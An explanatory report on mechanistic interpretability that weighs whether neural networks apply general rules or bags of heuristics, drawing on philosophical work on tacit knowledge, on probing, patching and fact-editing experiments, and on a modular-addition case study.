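# Interpretability evidence on whether neural networks implement general rules or bundles of heuristics

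## Why correct answers do not show what a network computes, and how researchers look inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program controlled by a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Engineers choose the procedure and the training examples, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to answer a question, and often they do not know what it is. Researchers in the field have long asked whether networks learn general rules or rely on many narrow heuristics that together produce the right outputs.

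Two imaginary machines add whole numbers below 1,000. The first, an adder, works column by column, carries where it must, and follows the same few steps for every pair. The second is a *look-up table*, which stores a million sums, one for each ordered pair, and returns the stored sum for the pair it is given. Its entries are independent, so an error at 47 + 85 would not affect the answer to 47 + 86. In this report, a *rule* is a general mapping from inputs to outputs that covers a whole domain, such as "add a and b". Both machines' answers fit that rule, but only the adder has a procedure that applies it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational look-up table, later nicknamed Blockhead, which finds each of its replies in an enormous list. Some have suspected that language models work in much this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe this view and argue against it in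 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Other machines would fall between the adder and the table. A *heuristic* is a response to a narrow condition that helps on only part of the domain. One heuristic might favour answers from 128 to 136 whenever the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 83 and 87. Another might favour answers ending in 2 whenever the last digits are 7 and 5. Neither is enough to solve 47 + 85 alone, but 132 is the only answer that fits both. A machine with thousands of these heuristics could answer most sums correctly, including sums absent from its training examples, without any single mechanism for addition. The literature calls this a *bag of heuristics*. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the language models it examined work this way, using "neither robust algorithms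 nor memorization". If a machine has enough heuristics to cover every pair of numbers, it becomes hard to say whether they amount to a rule, and the next section takes a standard for this from philosophy.

A tester who sees only answers can sometimes tell such machines apart. The table, for example, has no entry for 1,200 + 5. Testing on sums held back from training exposes a machine that stored only its training examples, but it is less effective at exposing a bag of heuristics, because heuristics also apply to new pairs of numbers. The held-back sums must also be absent from the training data, which is hard to ensure for language models because they train on so much of the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this contamination among the weaknesses of judging a model by its outputs.

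If two systems behave identically on every test available, more testing cannot tell them apart. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example, comparing a tiny recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a chain that passes its signal one way. Two time steps after the input, both produce outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials read at that delay can distinguish them, but a recording from an interior unit one step earlier can. The paper also proves that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a one-way network with the same output probabilities at that delay.

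Such differences also arise in training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Because the task is drawing, the researchers could display each hidden neuron's function as an image. The evolved networks built the picture from fairly orderly parts, while the conventionally trained ones built it from tangled fragments. Drawing one picture is a very small task, and the comparison does not establish how common such tangling is in large models.

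### The parts of a network

Most of the networks in later sections are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or, in some models, whole numbers such as 226. Each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, that passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. Every layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Apart from some rescaling,

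new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts, so researchers can ask what each part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several *heads*, and each head computes how much weight every position should give to the others, then copies a weighted mix of their contents. Barez and colleagues give the example of the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. An early head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the second B, a later head puts its weight on the position with that information and copies C forward. The two heads form a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task.

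MLPs work on one position at a time, and each consists of thousands of neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of vectors, a *key* and a *value*. The better the incoming stream matches the key, the more strongly the neuron activates. The neuron then writes the value, scaled by that activation, back to the stream. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in the model Llama3-8B activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the scores of answers in that range.

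Those scores are called *logits*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. For "226 − 68 =", the right answer is the most probable if 158 has the highest logit, and many small contributions from different neurons can add up to make it the highest.

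Researchers also look beyond single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A network may instead encode a property along a *direction*, a fixed combination of many neurons' activations. A set of such directions spans a *subspace*.

Some earlier experiments used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older recurrent design that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory vector from each word to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters and how much of the memory reaches the output.

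### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a toy network that clearly shows how the tools differ. It takes three digits, x, y and z, and returns their sum. It has three internal units: A holds x + y, B holds x + y + z, and C holds z. The output copies B.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations. It shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe on unit A recovers x + y perfectly, but nothing downstream uses unit A, so the network is not adding x and y first and z afterwards. Likewise, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on networks trained on language reliably recovered linguistic properties even where the models could not use those properties for their task.

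A probe with enough capacity can also learn the task itself by memorising its training labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from random features. One common check is to train the probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. Researchers subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property and call the difference selectivity. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more flexible ones. A probe's failure does not show that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

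In *ablation*, researchers remove part of a network and see what fails. They set the part's activation to zero or, less drastically, to its average over many inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the current input. In the toy network, zeroing unit A leaves the answer to 1 + 2 + 3 at 6, while zeroing unit B changes it to 0. Researchers can also ablate a single property if a probe has found a direction for it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes the component of the activations along such directions and measures the effect on the model's main task.

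If nothing fails when researchers disable a part, the part may still have been at work. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain why with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so removing the actual cause does not change the outcome. Something similar happens in GPT-2, an early language model. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a group of heads copies the name Mary to the output, and backup heads take over when researchers disable that group. When the researchers disrupted each group separately, the backups looked more important, because disrupting them caused a larger loss in performance (0.74) than disrupting the primary heads (0.14). When the researchers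 also held later components at their ordinary values, so that these could not compensate, disrupting the primary heads caused the larger loss (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups).

A large drop in performance can also mislead, because removing a part that many tasks need damages all of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task under study.

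*Activation patching* means copying an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes as predicted. Geiger and colleagues use it to test the hypothesis that a network adds x and y, stores the result at some location and then adds z. The test runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activation at that location, which should encode 9. It then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation pasted in. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3, or 12. The toy network fails this test at unit A, where patching leaves the output at 6. Patching unit B gives 15, as expected if that unit holds the sum of all three inputs.

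Patching can expose a mismatch between a network and its supposed algorithm that checking the network's answers would miss. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly on all four possible combinations. Its supposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and swapping the matching activations between every ordered pair of inputs yields 32 cases. The network's output matched the algorithm's in only 26 of them (81.25%).

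A successful swap does not show how the earlier layers produced the sum. An output of 12 is evidence that later layers take x + y from the patched location. The earlier layers might add the two digits, or they might retrieve the result from a stored list of a hundred pairs. Patching at that one location gives the same result in both cases.

*Steering* means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. Researchers often use the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts as the direction, and add a multiple of it to the residual stream. The best-known demonstration used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a feature in the model that activated on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers turned this feature up, the model brought conversations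 on any topic back to the bridge and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

This is good evidence that the feature can influence the output, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it in the same way in ordinary use. A strong intervention may change several properties at once or act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one kind of input may not work on another.

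### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they need to show that it produces the behaviour they are studying. A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers keep the circuit and replace the activations of everything else. Naganna and colleagues run both tests on neurons for arithmetic. In the knockout test they ablate only the chosen neurons, and in the keep-only test they ablate the other MLP neurons in the later layers. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. If other components can take over when a circuit is removed, it may be sufficient without being necessary. A head that only moves one of the numbers to the right position may be necessary but far from sufficient.

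*Faithfulness* puts a number on sufficiency: the share of the network's performance that the circuit recovers. (Some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is necessary as well.) Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so that a right answer scores 1. They take this measure for the full model, for the model with only the circuit intact, and for the model with every component set to its average, which serves as the floor. Then

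faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor).

If the floor is 0.2 and the circuit reaches 0.84, faithfulness is 0.64 / 0.8, or 0.8. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. That is high compared with the usual figure for circuits, which Barez and colleagues put at 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, though on a somewhat different measure.

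The faithfulness score can mislead because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing the signals around it, so its parts work on inputs unlike those in the intact model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since their score compares whole probability distributions and their test on new prompts counts matching answers. But restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had chosen, so the altered inputs explain at least part of the disagreement. Even a faithful circuit may not be the only one that fits the network, as a later section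 discusses.

Even a faithfulness of 1 would not show what kind of computation a circuit performs. A circuit that recovers everything could contain a column-by-column adder, a bag of heuristics or a look-up table. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics only by examining individual neurons within their circuit.

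## The causal-systematicity standard for crediting a system with a rule

The question of whether someone applies a rule or only produces the answers it would give was asked about people before it was asked about neural networks. Noam Chomsky explained people's command of language by rules that guide their speech even though they cannot state them. In 1970 W. V. Quine replied that many different sets of rules fit the same speech. If speakers can state none of them, it is hard to see what would make one set theirs and the others merely good descriptions. Sets of rules that agree about every sentence are *extensionally equivalent*, so we cannot tell from what speakers say which set they use.

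Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If pointy ears always appear with slit pupils in the pictures, and floppy ears with round pupils, a rule about ears and a rule about pupils may fit the network's answers equally well. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule fits better, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour.

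### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, and Martin Davies developed it in papers from 1987 to 1990. Evans used an invented language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, which gives 100 sentences. If *a* names John and F means "is bald", the sentence joining them means that John is bald.

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out two theories of this language. The first has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second has ten axioms that give what each name refers to, ten that give the condition for satisfying each predicate, and one that combines them by making a sentence true if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Both theories yield the same 100 meanings, and anyone who understands the whole language conforms to both.

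Evans looked for the difference in the causes of the speaker's understanding. On his account, a speaker has the structured theory if they have twenty internal states, one for each word. Each sentence engages two of these states, and each state helps explain the speaker's reaction to ten sentences. A speaker with the listed theory has 100 states, each responsible for one sentence.

Evans expected neurophysiology to settle the matter eventually, but he also named evidence that was easier to get. Speakers with the structured theory should understand a new sentence once they have met its two words in other sentences. If illness or forgetting leaves them unable to understand one sentence, they should tend to lose others that share a word with it. Wright thought Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiology as the final authority, because evidence of learning and loss would itself shape which neurophysiological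 theory people accepted. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage because they can read and alter every internal value without first needing a neurophysiological theory.

This does not make the twenty states beliefs. Wright explains why with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once poisoned it. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may also avoid it, but may instead hide it from the children or take small doses to build up a tolerance. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. Similarly, the state behind a word in the invented language contributes only to understanding sentences. Evans therefore spoke of *tacit knowledge*, a causal structure in a system that mirrors the structure of a theory, whether or not the system can state the theory.

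Some philosophers think even that phrase is too generous. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) concludes that such a structure is not knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts. Budding sets aside whether to call the structure knowledge and keeps the causal claim. Whether a network contains a rule also depends on that causal claim, which can be true of a system that understands nothing.

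### Changing one state and counting the effects

An experiment can test the causal claim even though the two systems initially agree about all 100 sentences. Suppose an experimenter alters the structured system's state for F so that it contributes "is happy" instead of "is bald". Ten sentences change their meaning, one for each name, and the other 90 stay the same. The listed system has no state for F, and altering its entry for "John is bald" changes only that sentence.

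A third system has two processors for F. One handles F after any of the first five names, and the other handles it after the remaining five. If the experimenter alters one processor, five of the ten sentences about baldness change and the other five don't. This system has more structure than the list, because the sentences in each group of five share a cause, but the ten sentences still have two separate explanations.

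Loss and revision can support different conclusions about whether a speaker has a structured theory or a list. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a case that Davies invented to show this. A speaker stores 100 separate sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two nutrients, one supplied by row and the other by column. If a supply line is blocked, the speaker loses the meanings of ten sentences that share a word. The structured theory predicts this pattern of loss, though the speaker has only a list. The supply lines keep the cells alive but carry no information about what the words mean. Davies therefore added revision to the evidence. If the speaker changes what one cell holds, the other cells in its row and column keep their old contents.

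| System | Sentences with F that fail after one loss | Sentences with F that change after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| One state for F | 10 | 10 |
| Two processors for F, five names each | 5 | 5 |
| List, one entry per sentence | 1 | 1 |
| List with shared supply lines | 10 | 1 |

The bottom row matters when reading an ablation study. Ablation tests the effect of loss, so a part whose removal ruins every answer may only supply inputs to other parts, as a head does when it carries numbers to the position where they are used. Activation patching is closer to revision because it replaces one meaningful value with another.

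*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision can reliably distinguish a rule from a list, since a similar trick might imitate the revision pattern too. For example, a list could come with a maintenance routine that copies any correction to the other nine entries for the same predicate. Revising one entry would then change ten sentences, even though the speaker still used a separate entry for each. Patching is less vulnerable to this trick because the researcher makes the change during a single run. An ordinary trained network's weights stay fixed during that run, so no routine can rewrite the other entries.

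Wright also objected that, even if the evidence shows that one state lies behind all ten sentences about John, someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add the causal claim that a single state in the speaker is involved in these ten. The expanded list fits the evidence as well as the structured theory does, so Wright saw no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about meaning. This is a serious problem for justifying a theory of meaning. It is much less serious for explaining how a network works, because the added causal claim is itself the finding that distinguishes a structured network from a list.

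### The missing twenty-first state

Evans counted 20 states, but the structured theory has 21 axioms. Wright points out that no state corresponds to the axiom for combining a name with a predicate. Davies considered a version of the theory that drops this axiom and builds the combining step into each of the ten predicate axioms, which leaves 20 axioms. In the subtitle of his 1987 paper, he asks whether a five per cent difference can matter.

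According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies thought that patterns of revision could separate these versions as well. For example, the combining step could be reversed so that a sentence is true when the thing named does *not* satisfy the predicate. If the system has one mechanism for combining, a single change reverses all 100 sentences. If each predicate has its own combining step, each change reverses only ten sentences, so reversing the whole language takes ten changes.

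Explaining how a network does arithmetic mostly means explaining how it combines the numbers. A network could use the same internal state for 47 in every sum that contains it, and likewise for 85, yet have no single mechanism that adds them. Evidence that a network represents its inputs systematically is therefore not enough to show that it applies the rule.

### Davies's three constraints

By 1990 Davies had generalized the account into a standard for any system that turns inputs into outputs. Budding divides this standard into three constraints and illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

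*Semantic description* requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, so that an observer can group them by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because they concern the same fact and have the same answer. Sentences about the Brandenburg Gate form another group. The network's internal parts need not have meanings that people can identify, though Budding considers it a promising research question whether they do.

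*Causal systematicity* is the central constraint. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern if the input-output transitions that fit the pattern also share a causal explanation. Davies asked whether some component "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". In the imaginary network, one causal common factor would produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another would produce "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence would have a separate route for each, so changing one route would not change the answer to even a close paraphrase.

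*Syntactic structure* links the first two constraints. A mechanism cannot respond to meaning directly, so the inputs that should trigger it must share a physical property it can respond to. A vending machine treats all coins of one value alike because they have the same size and weight. Davies required a comparable property in the network, such as a single unit or pattern of activation that is present for every input about the Eiffel Tower and absent for all others. He called such properties syntactic, a use of the word that has little to do with grammar.

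*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) defines a mechanism, as is usual in the philosophy of science, as an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. The whole network fits this definition, since it is an organised system that produces all of its answers. If it counted as the common factor, every network would pass. A candidate must therefore be a part that an experimenter can change while leaving other answers alone. Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (November 2025), draws criteria for such experiments from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which causes are the variables that change an outcome when someone intervenes on them. The interventions must be surgical, so that any change in the output traces back to the variable under study.

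Davies's standard may also give credit where philosophers would hesitate. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who predicts other people's heart rates by experimenting on a spare heart. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of predictions, much as separate axioms of a theory would. Changing one of these features would change only its own class of predictions. On Davies's account, this person has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal took this as a sign that the account could not distinguish having a theory of something from having a working specimen of it.

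The example only slightly weakens the case for using the standard to identify rules in networks. If a network contained a working replica of a column-by-column adder, nobody looking for a rule of addition would object that it was a replica. But the example does limit what we can conclude from a positive result, since a structure can pass and, like a heart, have nothing to do with knowledge.

### Davies's doubt about distributed networks

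Davies did not expect the networks of his day to meet this standard. In a *distributed* network, a concept is a pattern of activation over many units that varies with context. For example, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce similar but not identical patterns for coffee. Budding reports that Davies did not consider this similarity enough. Because the coffee inputs have no property that they all share exactly, different inputs may set off different causal processes, with no guarantee of a common factor. Such a network only approximates the structure he required.

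The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that this verdict puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, since neither would have common factors in Davies's sense. That seems wrong, because the same weights in a distributed network take part in many answers, whereas a table's entries are independent of one another. Schröder proposed a modified reading of causal systematicity, which he connected with the idea that one physical structure can be the basis of many dispositions. A diamond's crystal structure, for example, makes it both hard and transparent. On this reading, a network's many dispositions to answer could rest on one shared structure, while a table has a separate basis for each answer. He also distinguished whether a rule is psychologically real from whether that single rule has causal effects of its own, and allowed that a rule might be real without having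 such effects.

The amendment corrects the comparison with tables, but on its own it would be too lenient a test for distinguishing rules from heuristics. Every answer a network gives depends on the same set of weights. A network that had memorised a million unrelated sums would store them across overlapping weights, and so would a network full of heuristics. Answers can share a physical basis without sharing a method, so the experimenter still has to find out which answers change together and how they change.

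Budding instead weakens the third constraint. She requires only that the model place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of vectors, not that they share an identical property, so that it can detect their similarity and process them through a shared mechanism. She argues that a transformer's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, does this. She grants that it is difficult to confirm that nearby inputs take identical paths through the network, and relies on intervention studies for indirect evidence.

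The weaker version may not even be necessary for some patterns. Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer starts with a generic vector for each token, which later layers adjust to the context. The token "coffee" therefore starts with the same vector in both of Davies's phrases, and differences arise only in later layers. When a single token marks a pattern, as "226" marks every problem containing that number, something in the input does meet the original constraint. Other patterns have no such token. For example, 47 + 85 and 131 + 1 both come to 132 but have no number in common, and nothing requires their input vectors to be close. If one mechanism handles both sums, the network must have computed whatever they share.

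Closeness also does not show that two inputs share a mechanism, because a heuristic can apply to one input and not to its neighbour. In the first section's example, one heuristic required a first number from 45 to 49, so it applies to 49 but not to 50. Only an intervention can show whether the two cases have a common cause.

### Edited facts as evidence

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in language models. She discusses GPT-J, an early model. The researchers began with a method they call *causal tracing*. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" correctly. They then restored the original activations piece by piece and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. MLP modules in the middle layers mattered most.

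Meng and colleagues treated each of these modules as a store of keys and values. In this picture, the words "Space Needle" act as a key, and the module returns a value that encodes properties of the building, including its location. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), calculates a new key-value pair and changes the module's weights so that this pair replaces the old one at the last token of the subject, "Tower".

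They judged the edits by two measures that correspond closely to the counts in the hundred-sentence language. *Generalisation* measures whether the model also gives the new fact when the question is paraphrased, and *specificity* measures whether its answers about unrelated matters stay the same. If a model learns that the capital of France is Berlin, it should give that answer however the question is phrased, but not start naming Berlin as every country's capital. Generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, though neither was perfect. The effects could also extend beyond paraphrases. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

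Budding concludes that the edited modules behave roughly like causal common factors, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. The scores may be imperfect because some edits missed the common factor, or because the factors overlap, since one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. A fact might also be spread over several layers, so changing one module would reach only part of it.

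In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places that causal tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model stored the original fact at the edited location. One plausible reason edits elsewhere work is that each module adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Rome" may reach the later layers from any of several places.

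The result weakens the inference from editing to tacit knowledge in particular. ROME calculates the value it inserts to produce the new answer. If the answers to ten paraphrases then change together, they share a cause after the edit, but the researchers may have created that cause. Patching with an activation from another ordinary run is better evidence on this point, because the network produced that value itself and its later layers already had some way of using it.

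Even a flawless edit would be evidence only against the model having memorised whole sentences. These experiments test a single fact in many phrasings, and a common factor behind those phrasings is compatible with a separate entry for every building. The model could resemble the look-up table for addition, with an entry for each fact that works under any wording. The evidence does not bear on whether any general rule connects one fact with another.

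### A working test for the case studies

The case studies that follow, on modular addition, subject-verb agreement, Othello and arithmetic in language models, do not use Davies's vocabulary. The test below applies his standard to experiments on networks so that the studies can be compared. Its formulation is this report's own.

The causal-systematicity standard starts with researchers stating the pattern before they look at the network's parts. For example, the pattern "add any two whole numbers below 1,000" covers a million cases. If researchers chose the pattern afterwards, almost any part would look systematic. A researcher who found a neuron that responds to a scattered set of sums could always define the pattern as those sums.

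Next, researchers need a candidate for the common factor, which might be a neuron, a head, a direction or a larger subspace. Probes can suggest candidates.

The researchers then change the candidate and count. *Coverage* is the share of cases under the rule that change as predicted, and *specificity* is the degree to which cases outside the rule stay unchanged. When experimenters can score each case simply as changed or unchanged,

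coverage = cases under the rule that change as predicted / all cases under the rule that they test

specificity = cases outside the rule that stay unchanged / all cases outside the rule that they test.

In the hundred-sentence language, the rule for F has ten cases, with 90 outside it. Changing the single state for F gives a coverage of 10/10, changing one of the two half-processors gives 5/10, and changing one entry in the list gives 1/10. Specificity is 90/90 each time, so it does not separate the systems on its own. A crude measure of damage does not separate them either, because scrambling the last step before the output would disturb all ten cases with F and the other 90 as well. Coverage counts only outputs that change as predicted, so if the experimenter replaces "bald" with "happy" and the system produces nonsense for all ten sentences, coverage is zero.

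A high score doesn't show what the cases share, just as a successful swap doesn't show how the earlier layers produced x + y. An adding machine could copy one of a million stored sums into a register and print whatever the register holds. Changing the register would change the printed answer for every pair of numbers, so coverage would be complete. The machine would have a common mechanism from the register to the printer, but a million separate routes into the register. The register would therefore be only a *shared variable*, a value that many cases pass through. A *shared computation* is one mechanism that works out the value in all the cases.

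To look for a shared computation, the researcher has to change the part that produces the value. Suppose someone alters a column-by-column adder so that it carries 2 instead of 1 from the units to the tens. Then 47 + 85 gives 142 instead of 132, while 42 + 15 still gives 57. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so this one alteration raises 450,000 of the million answers by ten and leaves the rest unchanged. Changing a single entry in the million-sum table would change only one answer. In a real network, the comparable experiment alters weights or intermediate steps upstream of the value. This is harder than patching the value itself, because the researcher must already have a hypothesis about how the network computes it.

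### Several mechanisms for one rule

A network may contain more than one mechanism for a task, and the number of mechanisms matters less than how much of the domain each one covers. Suppose a system has two states for F, each able to handle all ten names. Altering one might change nothing if the system uses the other. The low measured coverage would be misleading, for much the same reason that ablation misled researchers about the backup heads in GPT-2. If the experimenter silences one state and alters the other, all ten sentences change. Each state is then a common factor for the whole pattern, and the system implements the rule in two places.

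In the system with two half-processors, by contrast, silencing one processor makes only five sentences lose their meaning, and altering the other changes only the other five. Each processor covers only half the pattern, so the ten sentences have no common cause even when both run together. If the division continues until each processor handles one name, the system becomes the list.

A mechanism can also split a computation among parts that each apply across the whole domain. A column-by-column adder, for example, may have separate parts for units, tens and hundreds. No part produces the whole answer, but every sum uses all three. By contrast, a heuristic that applies only when the first number is between 45 and 49 covers only part of the domain. Finding many components in a network does not by itself show which of these arrangements it uses.

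### Systematic relative to what?

A heuristic has a common cause for its own cases. For example, the Llama3-8B neuron from the first section, which promotes answers between 150 and 180, may well respond to 226 − 68 and 300 − 140 through the same key and push both answers the same way through the same value vector. It could score highly on coverage and specificity for subtractions with results in that range, but its coverage of subtraction as a whole is small. Even an entry in a look-up table is systematic over the one case it contains, so calling a system systematic or unsystematic requires specifying a pattern. The dispute between rules and heuristics is about the widest patterns.

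Whether to credit a system with a rule also depends on the level of description. Many people who add by columns have memorised the sum of each pair of digits, and an artificial adder could do the same with a table of 100 entries. This adder has only a list for adding two digits, but it has a common procedure for adding numbers below 1,000, which consults the list in every column. If an experimenter changes the entry for 7 + 5 from 12 to 13, then 47 + 85 becomes 133, and every other sum with a 7 above a 5 in some column also goes wrong in a predictable way. This affects 29,701 of the million ordered pairs, whereas changing one entry in the machine that stores every sum whole changes only one answer.

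## Complete reverse-engineering of small networks: modular addition

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the *modulus*. Clock time uses a modulus of 12. Eight hours after nine o'clock is five o'clock, because 9 + 8 = 17, and 17 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 5. The task suits the causal-systematicity standard well because the rule is exact, researchers can state it before they examine the network, and there are few enough cases to check every one.

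Modular addition is also the subject of one of the fullest accounts of how a trained network gets its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, then predicts (a + b) mod 113. It was trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 5 follows 4, and the network has to learn any such structure from the examples.

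### Adding angles

The method that Nanda and colleagues found represents numbers as angles. If the modulus is p, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, this automatically gives the sum modulo p.

With p = 7, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

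The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09 = 0.97 after rounding. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2.

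The last step compares this point with the position of every possible answer c. The score for c is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 for the right answer and less for the others. However, the right answer's neighbours also score well. In the example, 2 scores 1.00 while 1 and 3 each score 0.62, a lead of 0.38. With a modulus of 113, the lead would be about 0.0015.

The network widens the lead by using several circles at once. On a circle of *frequency* k, each number is k times as many steps from the start, so numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. The total score for c is

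score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where 2π is a full turn in radians. For a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, the scores are:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
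| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Summed over the three frequencies, the score for 2 is 3.5 higher than the score for any other answer. These are all the distinct frequencies for p = 7, because k and 7 − k give the same cosines. A modulus of 113 allows 56, and the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer.

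### The evidence inside the network

The first evidence came from the embedding, the table of vectors that represent the input tokens. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies, to analyze how these vectors vary across the input numbers 0 to 112. Only six frequencies had substantial strength, whereas arbitrary values would contain all 56. The later parts of the network used five of these six.

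The output weights, which turn the activations of the 512 neurons into 113 scores, had the same structure. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt these weights from ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of the weights' overall size. If the network adds angles, the activations along each pair of directions should follow the cosine and sine of the summed angle. A single term, the cosine or sine of that angle, explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each direction.

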